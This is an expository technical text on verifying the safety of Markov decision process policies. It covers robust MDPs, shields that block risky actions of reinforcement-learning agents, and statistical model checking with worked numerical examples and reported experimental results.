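In a robust MDP, an agent chooses actions while an opponent, called nature, chooses transition probabilities from U. Iyengar proved a counterpart of the agreement theorem for this setting. As Suilen and colleagues state it, if U is (s,a)-rectangular and both the agent and nature use memoryless policies, the agent's best worst-case reward is the same under static and dynamic uncertainty.

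Rectangularity also makes the worst case easy to compute. Some shields for uncertain models use a robust value, which requires finding the most harmful permitted distribution for each action. Because the choices are independent, this can be done one action at a time. For intervals, Suilen and colleagues describe a procedure that sorts the possible next states from worst to best and gives each its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to each state's highest permitted probability.

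Suppose an action can lead to three places:

| Next state | Its harm probability | Permitted interval | Most harmful choice | Safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad state | 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| risky state | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| safe end | 0 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. The most harmful choice assigns 0.2 of this to the bad state, which reaches its upper limit, and the other 0.2 to the risky state. The harm probability is then 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.46. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the safest choice, with a harm probability of 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.22. Robust value iteration repeats this small calculation for every action in every round.

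Without rectangularity, nature's best choice in one state depends on its choices elsewhere, and no such local calculation is possible. Suilen and colleagues summarise what Wiesemann and colleagues proved about expected discounted rewards under static uncertainty. The results below are for convex sets, which contain every weighted average of their members:

| Type of convex set | Kind of policy that suffices | Computing a given policy's worst case |
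|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time |
| s-rectangular | memoryless, randomised | polynomial time |
| not rectangular | with memory, randomised | NP-hard |

According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the two rectangular types are in general the only uncertainty sets for which Bellman-type equations give the correct worst case. Some other sets are compatible with such equations, but they don't lead to a genuinely different assessment of a policy. An evaluator who wants a less pessimistic bound because several unknowns are linked must therefore use methods that need more computation. Many evaluators assume (s,a)-rectangularity instead. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes this assumption as common in reinforcement learning and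 statistical model checking, although it gives more conservative values than the alternatives. Hashemi and colleagues likewise treat dynamic resolution as a relaxation of static resolution, which is often intractable.

Some researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction with the same main title as the survey, includes a class called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" among its non-rectangular sets. The name refers to a limit on how many probabilities can depart from their normal values. The fault at one of two checkpoints has this form, with a limit of one.

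The middle row of the table needs randomised policies because nature must choose without seeing the agent's action. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the expected rewards of two actions depend on an unknown x between 0.1 and 0.9. The first action's expected reward falls to its minimum of 55 when x is 0.9, and the second's falls to the same minimum when x is 0.1. If nature sees the agent's action before picking x, it can hold the agent to an expected reward of 55 whatever the agent does. If nature must pick x without seeing the action, the agent can choose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. Any change in x then raises one action's expected reward as much as it lowers the other's, so the agent's expected reward is 75 for every x.

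### One of several environments

Sometimes the modeller can list the possible transition functions. Raskin and Sankur introduced a model for this case in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). A multi-environment MDP is a finite collection of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of these MDPs is the real one for the whole run, and the agent isn't told which. Suilen and colleagues classify these models as robust MDPs with static uncertainty that are, in general, not rectangular. They mention robotics as an application, since a robot may have to act in any of several possible worlds.

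Evaluating a finished policy in such a model is easy. One computes its harm probability in each environment and reports the highest. In the two-checkpoint example, the probability is 0.4 in both environments.

Finding the best policy is harder, because an agent can learn during the run which environment it is in. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. The left door is harmful in environment 1 and the right door in environment 2. Before choosing, the robot passes a lamp that briefly flashes red in environment 1 and green in environment 2.

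| Policy | Harm in environment 1 | Harm in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| always left | 1 | 0 |
| always right | 0 | 1 |
| fair coin at the doors | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| right after red, left after green | 0 | 0 |

The last policy needs memory because the lamp is off again by the time the robot reaches the doors. It also depends on the environment staying the same. If the environment could change between the lamp and the doors, the flash would carry no information, and no policy could guarantee a harm probability below 1/2. When the environment is fixed but unknown, an analysis that lets it change at every step therefore misses the benefit of learning and might lead a designer to reject a safe policy.

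The possibility of learning also makes the problem computationally hard. According to Suilen and colleagues, deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete when the number of environments may vary. PSPACE is a class of problems that contains NP and is probably much larger. The corresponding problem is harder still for general partially observable MDPs, where the hidden part of the state may change during the run.

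### Randomising once or at each step

A policy that chooses at random can also do so once at the start or again at every step. Suppose an agent chooses twice between two actions, a and b, and harm follows if it takes the same action both times.

| When the agent tosses a fair coin | a, a | a, b | b, a | b, b | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once, to pick "always a" or "always b" | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
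| before each action | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both rows the agent takes action a with probability 1/2 at each step, so no one can tell the two apart from records of single steps. If harm instead followed from taking two different actions, its probability would be 0 when the agent chooses once at the start and 1/2 when it chooses again at every step.

This matters when a team has two finished policies and picks between them at random. If it draws once per run, the harm probability is the average of the two policies' harm probabilities. In the three-state example, drawing once between "alpha, then gamma" and "beta, then delta" gives (0.271 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1855. Drawing again at each choice gives 0.18775, the fair-coin result from earlier. This is the average over all four combinations, because drawing again also produces the mixed runs "alpha, then delta" and "beta, then gamma".

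In game theory, a player using a mixed strategy picks a deterministic strategy at random before play starts, while a player using a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two kinds of strategy are interchangeable if the player has perfect recall, meaning that the player never forgets anything they have observed or done. Each mixed strategy then has a behaviour strategy that gives every outcome the same probability whatever the other players do, and vice versa.

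For a scheduler that remembers the whole path, the conversion from a draw at the start to separate choices is

σ(a | path) = (total weight of the drawn policies that fit the path and now take a) / (total weight of the drawn policies that fit the path)

where a policy fits the path if it would have taken all the actions on it. In the example, the draw between "always a" and "always b" becomes "toss a coin for the first action, then repeat it". After a first a, only "always a" still fits, so the formula gives a second a with probability 1.

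The second step of this rule requires the agent to remember its first action. Without memory, an agent that is in the same state at both steps must use the same probability q for action a each time. Its harm probability is then q² + (1 − q)², which equals 1 only if q is 0 or 1, when the agent isn't randomising. Replacing the two separate tosses with one draw also requires memory, because the agent must draw from four plans, and the plans "a, then b" and "b, then a" require it to know which step it is at.

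If only the probability of reaching a bad state matters, a memoryless scheduler can sometimes replace a single draw. When the team in the three-state example draws one policy per run, a run reaches s1 with probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95, and it reaches s1 and then takes gamma with probability 0.45. A memoryless scheduler that takes alpha with probability 0.5 and, in s1, takes gamma with probability 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.474, has the same harm probability of 0.1855. However, its runs sometimes take delta after alpha, which never happens when the team draws one policy per run.

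With a deadline, this trick can fail even for a single harm. In the example with modes a and b and two steps, drawing the mode once gives at most 0.5. Tossing the same biased coin at each visit gives at most about 0.51, when mode a has probability about 0.79. Only a scheduler whose choice depends on the step reaches 0.6.

The difference between one draw and many also matters when a modeller replaces an unknown with its average. If each checkpoint is equally likely to have the fault, the average risk is 0.2 at each. Two independent risks of 0.2 give 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is lower than the true value of 0.4 because the fault can't be absent from both checkpoints. Averaging can also overstate the risk. Suppose half of all machines never cause harm and the other half cause it with probability 0.02 at each step. Over 100 steps, the harm probability for a randomly chosen machine is 0.5 · (1 −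 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 0.43. A model that gives every machine the average risk of 0.01 per step yields about 0.63.

### Which uncertainties stay fixed

The right resolution depends on what the uncertainty stands for in the real system.

| Source of uncertainty | Behaviour during a run | Suitable resolution |
|---|---|---|
| an unknown machine constant, such as a sensor's error rate | stays the same | once-and-for-all |
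| the location of a manufacturing fault | stays the same | once-and-for-all |
| weather or traffic | changes for its own reasons | at-every-step |
| an opponent | may change in response to the agent | at-every-step |
| several real states merged into one | depends on which real state the system is in | at-every-step |

Dutreix and Coogan note that probability intervals arise when engineers divide a continuous space into a finite number of cells. The probability of moving from one cell to the next then depends on the exact position within the cell, which can differ on every visit. No single number in the interval is therefore correct for the whole run, as one would be if the interval reflected only measurement error.

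Whether to choose once or at every step also depends on the length of a run. Weather that changes over hours is effectively fixed for a robot whose task takes two minutes. A brake's failure rate is constant over one trip but rises over years of wear, so a model that covers the brake's whole life shouldn't treat the rate as fixed.

Some probabilities change in a known direction over time. Sproston mentions operators who grow tired, drones that face more risk of damage the longer they search a hazardous zone, and trains whose doors are more likely to fail to shut as passengers gather on the platform. In one of his examples, a task takes between 1 and 3 units of time and succeeds after x units with probability (x + 1)/4, which rises from 0.5 to 1. Sproston converts such models into interval MDPs, but only if the clock takes a whole-number value between any two steps whose probabilities depend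 on it. This condition prevents the time chosen for one step from restricting the choice at the next, so the environment can choose independently each time.

If nobody knows whether a quantity stays fixed, it is safer to compute an upper bound on harm by assuming that the quantity is chosen again at every step, because this includes every case in which it stays fixed. Assuming that a changing quantity is fixed can make the bound too low. In the deadline example, an evaluator who wrongly assumed a fixed mode would certify a limit of 0.5, although the probability of harm can reach 0.6.

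## Checking each action against a safety threshold during a run

A safety threshold usually applies to a whole run. For example, the probability of ever reaching a bad state may have to stay at or below 0.2. But a shield must allow or block actions one at a time. The simplest shields block any action whose risk exceeds a local limit. Even if every action in a run passes this check, the run's overall risk can still exceed the threshold.

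### How local limits add up

The shield of Jansen and colleagues rates an action by its Q_min, the harm probability if all later choices are the safest. It allows action a in state s if

δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. (It is unrelated to the action called delta in the three-state example.) Later papers call this a δ-shield. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as dangerous as the safest one.

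In the three-state example, V_min is 0.1 in both s0 and s1, and alpha and gamma each have a Q_min of 0.19. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both actions, since 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 is less than 0.1. But an agent that takes alpha and then gamma has a harm probability of 0.271. Neither Q_min includes the other action's risk, because alpha's is calculated for an agent that takes delta in s1, and gamma's is calculated from s1, which the agent reaches only if alpha caused no harm.

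The problem grows with the number of choices. If the model had ten states like s0 in a row before s2, every risky action would still have a rating of 0.19, but an agent that took all of them would have a harm probability of 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.69. A fixed limit of 0.2 on Q_min would also allow all ten. In general, n choices that pass the δ-test can raise the harm probability from V_min to V_min / δⁿ, capped at 1.

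Even a single allowed action can exceed the threshold, because δ has no fixed relation to the threshold. In the three-state example, the shield with δ = 0.5 allows alpha. If the threshold is 0.1, taking alpha exceeds it regardless of what the agent does next. In other models the δ-shield is too strict. If V_min(s) is 0, then for any δ above 0 the shield allows only actions whose Q_min is also 0. It therefore blocks an action with a risk of one in a billion, even if the threshold is 0.2.

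Despite these weaknesses, the δ-shield helped in early experiments. In Jansen and colleagues' smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, it raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%.

### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues asked what a better shield could achieve. They define a shield as a rule that takes the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice the system carries out. A choice assigns a probability to each action, so the history contains the probabilities the agent used as well as the actions it drew. When one of their shields blocks a choice, it removes all but the safest actions and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, if it blocks a choice that gives alpha and beta probability 1/2 each, and beta is safer, it returns beta with probability 1.

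Ideally, a shield would be safe, meaning that it keeps the probability of harm within the threshold whichever policy the agent follows. It would also never change the choices of a safe policy, one that meets the threshold without the shield.

With a threshold of 0, a shield that allows only the safest actions has both properties. Any other action has a positive probability of causing harm, even if only the safest actions follow, so a policy that might take it is unsafe, and the shield can detect this from a single choice.

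Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both properties. In the MDP for a threshold of 0.5, the start state has only one action, which leads to a left room or a right room with probability 0.5 each. In each room the agent can be careful, which ends the run safely, or reckless, which always leads to the bad state.

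| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Harm probability | Safe at threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| 2 | reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield leaves every safe policy alone.

1. If the run enters the left room and the agent proposes to be reckless, the shield must allow it, because the agent may be following policy 2.
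2. If the run enters the right room and the agent proposes to be reckless, the shield must allow that too, because the agent may be following policy 3.
3. An agent with policy 4 produces the same history and the same proposal in the left room as policy 2, and in the right room as policy 3. The shield therefore allows both of its reckless choices.
4. Policy 4 runs unchanged and causes harm with probability 1, so the shield isn't safe.

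The example can be adapted to other thresholds by changing only the first step. For a threshold of 0.1, the start can lead to each room with probability 0.05, directly to the bad state with probability 0.05, and to the safe end otherwise. A policy that is reckless in only one room then has a harm probability of exactly 0.1, and one that is reckless in both has 0.15.

A shield must work for any policy, and during a run it observes only the agent's choice in the room that the run enters. More memory or computing power would not reveal the choice in the other room. An evaluator with the finished policy can look up both choices and reject policy 4 before the run starts.

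### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

A shield can replace the missing information with an assumption. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent makes the safest choices on all the paths the run didn't take, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it makes the most harmful choices on them. Each keeps a running total along the path the run took.

For the optimistic shield, this total is the incurred risk, the weighted sum of excess risk described earlier. The pessimistic shield uses the incurred safety, which has the same weights but measures how much less dangerous the agent's choices were than the most harmful ones:

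incurred safety = Σ over steps k so far of Pr(path up to step k) · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max of the choice at step k)

Both sums include the agent's proposed choice. For a threshold ν, the optimistic shield allows this choice if the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s0). The pessimistic shield allows it if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s0) − ν.

Suppose the threshold in the three-state example is 0.2 and the agent proposes to toss a fair coin between alpha and beta in s0.

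| Shield | Running total | Requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimistic | 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | allow the coin |
| pessimistic | 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 | replace the coin with beta |

If the agent then proposes gamma in s1, the optimistic shield also allows it. The path through beta has probability 0.5, so gamma raises the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.09. The path through alpha has probability 0.45, so gamma raises the total there to 0.0855. Both totals are below 0.1, but this policy's harm probability is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305, which is above the threshold of 0.2. On each path, the shield calculated the risk as if the agent would take delta on the other path.

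Under the pessimistic shield, the agent takes beta in s0, which gives an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This already meets the requirement of 0.071, so the shield then allows gamma, and the total harm probability is 0.19. The shield would also have let the agent take alpha in s0 with a probability of up to about 0.12, because the harm probability would then stay within 0.2 even if the agent took gamma on every path.

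Each shield has one of the two ideal properties. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy. The excess over all paths adds up to the policy's harm probability minus V_min(s0), and the excess on a single path can't exceed this total. For a safe policy, the incurred risk therefore never exceeds ν − V_min(s0). By the same reasoning, the incurred safety on one path is at most V_max(s0) minus the policy's harm probability. Once the incurred safety reaches V_max(s0) − ν, the policy must be safe, so the pessimistic shield can allow any action from then on.

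They also satisfy weaker versions of the properties they lack. At every point in a run, the choices the optimistic shield has allowed are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield blocks a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. These guarantees can be weak, as the example with two rooms shows. The optimistic shield lets the agent be reckless in both rooms, because each path has an incurred risk of exactly 0.5. The pessimistic shield doesn't let it be reckless in either, because it evaluates each room as if the agent would be reckless in the other.

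### Deciding in advance where to allow risk

Between these extremes, a shield for the two rooms could allow recklessness on the left and forbid it on the right, which would keep the harm probability at most 0.5 for every agent. More generally, for any p between 0 and 1, the shield could let the agent be reckless with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The harm probability would still be at most 0.5, since 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5.

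Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it is safe and no other safe shield allows all the same policies and more. They prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that some policy can meet. There are usually many, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. In the example, each value of p gives a different saturated shield, and somebody has to decide which room matters more to the agent's task. The optimistic shield goes wrong because it allows every choice that at least one saturated shield allows. The pessimistic shield allows only policies that all saturated shields allow. Whether it allows all of those policies is an open conjecture.

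Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield in general, but they can approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the agent's earlier runs. Each entry records a history and the choice the agent proposed next. For each entry, they calculate the highest probability of harm under any agent if the shield also allowed this choice. If that probability is within the threshold, they allow the choice. Otherwise, they leave the shield unchanged.

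If a log for the two rooms contains "left, reckless" and then "right, reckless", the first entry raises the highest harm probability from 0 to 0.5, so the shield accepts it. The second would raise it to 1, so the shield rejects it. With the entries in the opposite order, the shield would accept "right, reckless" and reject "left, reckless". The order of the log can therefore greatly affect which choices the shield allows, and an unimportant choice added early may leave too little room under the threshold for one the agent needs later.

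This offline method requires a log before the agent starts. The online version expands the shield between episodes, when it can add new choices from the episode that just ended. The shield stays fixed during an episode, so it blocks a reckless choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if it will allow the same choice in the next episode.

Updating the shield within the episode would avoid this delay, but Heck and colleagues show that it can break safety. Suppose the shield so far allows only careful choices and the agent follows policy 4. If the run enters the left room, the shield checks whether it could add "left, reckless", finds that the highest harm probability would be 0.5, and allows the choice immediately. If the run enters the right room instead, the shield does the same for "right, reckless". Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the agent is reckless whichever room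 it enters, so the episode's harm probability is 1.

The error resembles the example in which someone places a hazard after seeing how a coin landed. With updates during the episode, the shield selects the room where it allows reckless actions after chance has determined which room the run enters. With updates between episodes, that room is fixed before the run starts, and the run enters it only half the time.

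### Results on four models

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management system that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone-delivery tasks. These four models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each was run with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safer choices, and an agent that chose actions uniformly at random. Testing each agent at three thresholds in each model gave 36 combinations.

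V_min is 0 at the start of all four models, so the original δ-shield blocked every risky choice. The researchers therefore also tested an additive δ-shield, which limits the difference between an action's rating and the best one instead of their ratio. The table gives some of the results, with the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed in brackets:

| Model and agent | Threshold | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield |
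|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (84.8%) |
| small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (20.7%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
| small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 (72.2%) | 0.052 (83.9%) | 0 (72.2%) |
| large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16.0%) | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |

In the power-management model, the additive δ-shield allowed every choice the greedy agent made, so the harm probability stayed at 0.479, almost ten times the threshold. The offline shield reduced it to 0.050 while allowing about 85% of the choices. The harm probability exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations with the additive δ-shield and in none with the offline shield.

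In the last two rows of the table, the additive δ-shield met the threshold and allowed more choices than the offline shield. In the large drone task, it also caused less harm. But its test does not guarantee such results, and a designer would have to analyse the shielded agent afterwards to learn whether it had worked.

The offline shield in these tests came from a million steps of the same agent's behaviour. Its safety guarantee covers any agent, but it might block far more of another agent's choices. The shield was also little help to random agents. In the small drone task it allowed no more than the strictest shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history exactly.

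A memoryless version of the shield can learn faster from the same log. For the random agent in the power-management model at a threshold of 0.2, it allowed nearly all choices, while the offline shield with full histories allowed 84.1%. But in the corridor, with the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.1, ignoring the history reduced the share of choices allowed from 20.2% to 2.0%. In the three-state example, memory matters at a threshold of 0.2 because gamma is acceptable after beta but not after alpha, and a memoryless shield can't distinguish the two cases.

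In most cases, the online shield allowed only slightly fewer choices than the offline one, and it handled at least 700 proposals per second. The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as allowing only the safest actions. The optimistic shield failed badly in some tests. In the large drone task at a threshold of 0.2, the greedy agent had a harm probability of 0.586 under this shield.

The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. For the greedy agent in the power-management model, the optimistic shield allowed essentially every choice, yet the harm probability in simulation was about 0.16 instead of 0.479. The difference probably reflects harm after step 50, when the simulations ended. All the guarantees require exact knowledge of the MDP.

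### Letting the agent declare its risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield and proves that every policy it admits is safe and that it admits every safe policy. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the shield receives more information from the agent, and "admits" has a weaker meaning, than in the theorem.

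The agent starts with a budget equal to the threshold. Whenever it proposes an action, it must also declare a new budget for every state that the action might lead to. If its current budget is y, the shield accepts action a with the declared budgets v if

Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ y, and v(s′) ≥ V_min(s′) for every next state s′

The agent can therefore move risk from one possible future to another, but it can't raise the average. A bad state always needs a budget of 1, because its V_min is 1. If the agent chooses at random, the average also covers its possible actions and declarations.

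In the three-state example with a threshold of 0.2, the agent begins in s0 with a budget of 0.2. If it takes alpha, the bad state uses up 0.1 · 1, so the budget v for s1 must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9 · v ≤ 0.2, which limits v to about 0.111. In s1, delta needs a budget of 0.1 and gamma needs 0.19, so the shield allows only delta. If the agent takes beta instead, it can keep its full budget of 0.2 and later take gamma. The budget is the only information about the past that the shield needs.

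The rule guarantees safety because the expected budget never rises during a run. Every run that has reached a bad state has a budget of 1, and no budget is negative, so the probability of having reached a bad state is at most the expected budget, which is at most the threshold. The agent also always has an allowed action. Its budget in a state is always at least that state's V_min, so it can take the safest action and declare each next state's V_min as its budget there.

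In the example with two rooms, the agent must divide a budget of 0.5 before it knows which room the run will enter. An agent with policy 2 declares 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the declaration and later allows the agent to be reckless on the left. An agent with policy 3 declares 0 for the left and 1 for the right, which the shield also accepts. Policy 4 would need a budget of 1 in both rooms, so the average would be 1 and the shield rejects it at the start.

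The declarations supply the information that the shield lacked in the impossibility proof. A shield as Heck and colleagues define it receives the same input from policies 2 and 4 when the run enters the left room, but here the two policies have to make different declarations before then. In effect, the agent picks one of the saturated shields at the start of the run. Declaring p for the left room and 1 − p for the right gives the agent exactly the permissions described earlier.

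The two methods also define "admits" differently. Heck and colleagues require the shield to leave the choices of a safe policy unchanged. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require only that, for every safe policy, the shield allows some way of acting and declaring budgets that earns at least as much reward, up to a small error. A policy that outputs only actions can't run under this second shield until someone adds budget declarations, and poor declarations can block a safe policy. For instance, if an agent with policy 2 declares 0.5 for each room, the shield prevents it from being reckless on the left with probability 1. The method is therefore better suited to an agent that learns to declare budgets during training than to one already trained elsewhere.

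The loss in total reward arises because a computer may have only an upper bound on V_min. There is no loss with exact values. If the bound exceeds V_min by at most e, and at the start is below the threshold by a margin m, then the loss is at most 2B · e / (e + m), where B is the largest absolute value of the total reward. For example, an error of 0.001 and a margin of 0.1 give a loss of at most about 2% of B. If the shield merges states that look equally safe, the result also needs an assumption about the information lost by merging them.

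*Robust Shielding* extends the shield from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which required known probabilities for everything relevant to safety. The new version accepts an interval for each probability and uses the most harmful values the intervals allow, both in the average and in place of V_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the intervals by sampling every action in every state of a simulator. The safety guarantee holds with the confidence chosen for the intervals, which was 95% in their experiments.

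They compared this robust shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, using two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With few or moderately many samples, the shield based on exact estimates often missed the required safety level, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shield met the required level except with the smallest samples in a slippery version of Pac-Man, which left the intervals too wide for any robust shield to meet the threshold. Its agents earned lower rewards at first, but these rose as more data narrowed the intervals. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the experiments alone are weak evidence of safety, and the case for the robust shield depends mainly on the proof.

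Sampling every action requires a simulator. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also gives the agent a risk budget but replaces the model with a learned estimate of future costs. Its bound on the expected cost during training depends on the estimate's accuracy, so an agent that underestimates future costs can exceed its limit while passing every test.

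## Estimating safety by simulation when choices are open

To solve the Bellman equations, a model checker needs a value for every state, which is infeasible for the largest models. Statistical model checking instead estimates the harm probability by simulating the model many times, drawing every chance event at random, and counting the runs that reach a bad state. PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* explains that the simulator generates these runs directly from the model's description, without building the complete model. But the harm probability is defined only once a scheduler has resolved every choice.

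### How many runs an estimate needs

Suppose the policy makes all the choices, so every run comes from the same Markov chain with harm probability p. If h of N independent runs cause harm, the estimate of p is h/N. By a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, this estimate is off by e or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2Ne²). To keep that probability at or below d, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

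For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), this gives ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

| Error e | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of states, which is the method's main advantage. But reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs, and an estimate with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish a harm probability of 0.001 from 0. If none of the 18,445 runs causes harm, the evaluator can calculate a tighter bound. A chain with harm probability p produces no harm in N runs with probability (1 − p)^N. For N = 18,445, this falls below 0.05 once p exceeds about 0.00016, so the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.00016.

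Every run also has to end. If the simulator stops runs after a fixed number of steps, the estimate covers only harm that occurs before then.

### How simulators fill in open choices

A simulator can't leave a choice open, because it needs an action to continue the run. Many tools implicitly pick an action uniformly at random, according to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025). In the three-state example, such a tool reports a harm probability of about 0.188, while the worst case is 0.271. More runs only narrow the confidence interval around 0.18775. With a safety threshold of 0.2, the system would seem to pass even though its worst case exceeds the threshold.

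Fixing the policy removes only part of the nondeterminism. If the agent always takes beta in s0 and the environment chooses in s1, uniform simulation gives a harm probability of 0.145, but the environment can raise it to 0.19.

The gap can be far larger. Suppose a run contains ten choices between two actions, and exactly one of the 1,024 possible sequences causes harm, and it always does. Uniform simulation finds harm in about 0.1% of runs, or about 18 of 18,445, while the worst-case probability of harm is 1. With twenty choices, only one sequence in 1,048,576 is harmful, and there is about a 98% chance that all 18,445 runs are harmless. The evaluator would then report a harm probability of at most 0.00016, even though an opponent choosing the actions could cause harm in every run.

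*Probability estimation for MDPs*, part of the documentation for the statistical model checker Plasma Lab, describes two defaults. If a modeller declares a model as a Markov chain but several transitions are possible in some state, the tool chooses among them uniformly at random. If the modeller declares it as an MDP, the tool draws a new random scheduler for each run.

The second default also produces an average. In the three-state example, this is again 0.18775, the mean over the four deterministic schedulers. The two defaults can give different results if a run returns to the same state, because a memoryless scheduler then repeats its earlier action, while a new uniform choice may pick a different one. Neither default searches for the worst case. Plasma Lab has separate algorithms for that, which the user must select.

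Some other tools avoid the issue. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues describe UPPAAL SMC as working on models in which everything is random. The related tool UPPAAL Stratego handles the issue explicitly. It first computes which choices satisfy a set of hard constraints, then uses reinforcement learning to pick among them, and finally simulates the result.

Uniform simulation causes no error when the open choices don't affect the harm probability. For example, the order in which two components run may not matter if they never interact. Some algorithms detect and remove such choices during simulation, but they work only for models in which every open choice is of this kind.

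### Learning a harmful scheduler

When the choices do matter, one remedy is to use the simulations to search for a scheduler that causes as much harm as possible. Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a form of reinforcement learning:

1. Start with a scheduler that chooses uniformly in every state.
2. Simulate it and score each action in each state by the share of runs through it that ended in harm.
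3. Give most of the probability in each state to the action with the highest score, divide the rest according to the scores, and average the result with the old scheduler.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds. Most of the tests used 30 rounds of 2,000 runs.
5. Keep only the best action in each state, and test the resulting scheduler against the safety threshold by ordinary statistical model checking.

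If the scheduler exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns "False" along with the scheduler, which engineers can use for debugging. Otherwise it starts again, and after a set number of failed attempts it returns "Probably True".

In the three-state example, with enough runs, the first-round scores are about 0.2305 for alpha, 0.145 for beta, 0.19 for gamma and 0.1 for delta. Suppose step 3 gives 90% of the probability to the best action in a state and divides the other 10% among all the actions there in proportion to their scores. Alpha then gets 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.2305 / 0.3755, or about 0.961, and averaging this with the old value of 0.5 gives 0.731.

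| Stage | Probability of alpha | Probability of gamma | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| after one round | 0.731 | 0.733 | 0.227 |
| best actions only | 1 | 1 | 0.271 |

The method depends on some of the early runs being harmful. In the example with twenty choices, the probability that any of the first 2,000 runs is harmful is only about 0.002, and if none is, every action has a score of 0.

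Henriques and colleagues tested the algorithm on a protocol that lets only one process at a time into a critical section. One process has a bug that sometimes lets it enter when it shouldn't. With 10 to 100 processes, the model has between about 10⁴ and 10³¹ states, and the highest probability of a violation is 0.988 in each case. The algorithm found schedulers with estimated violation probabilities between 0.9825 and 0.9869. The smallest model took 98 seconds and the largest just under two hours.

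The results were much worse on randomly generated models, where no part of the state space matters more than another. After five hours, the best schedulers typically reached the target with a probability of about 20%, but the true maximum was above 60% in most cases. An evaluator who took 20% as the worst case would have understated the danger by a factor of three.

"Probably True" depends on an assumption about how often the learning succeeds. If each attempt finds a sufficiently harmful scheduler with probability c whenever one exists, then ln(x) / ln(1 − c) attempts reduce the probability of missing it to x. With c = 0.5, seven attempts give 99% confidence. With c = 0.01, the same confidence takes 459 attempts, and the ten used in many of the tests give less than 10% confidence. Nobody knows c for a new model. In one test on a network protocol, with a threshold of 0.95, some executions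 of the whole algorithm found a scheduler above the threshold and others didn't.

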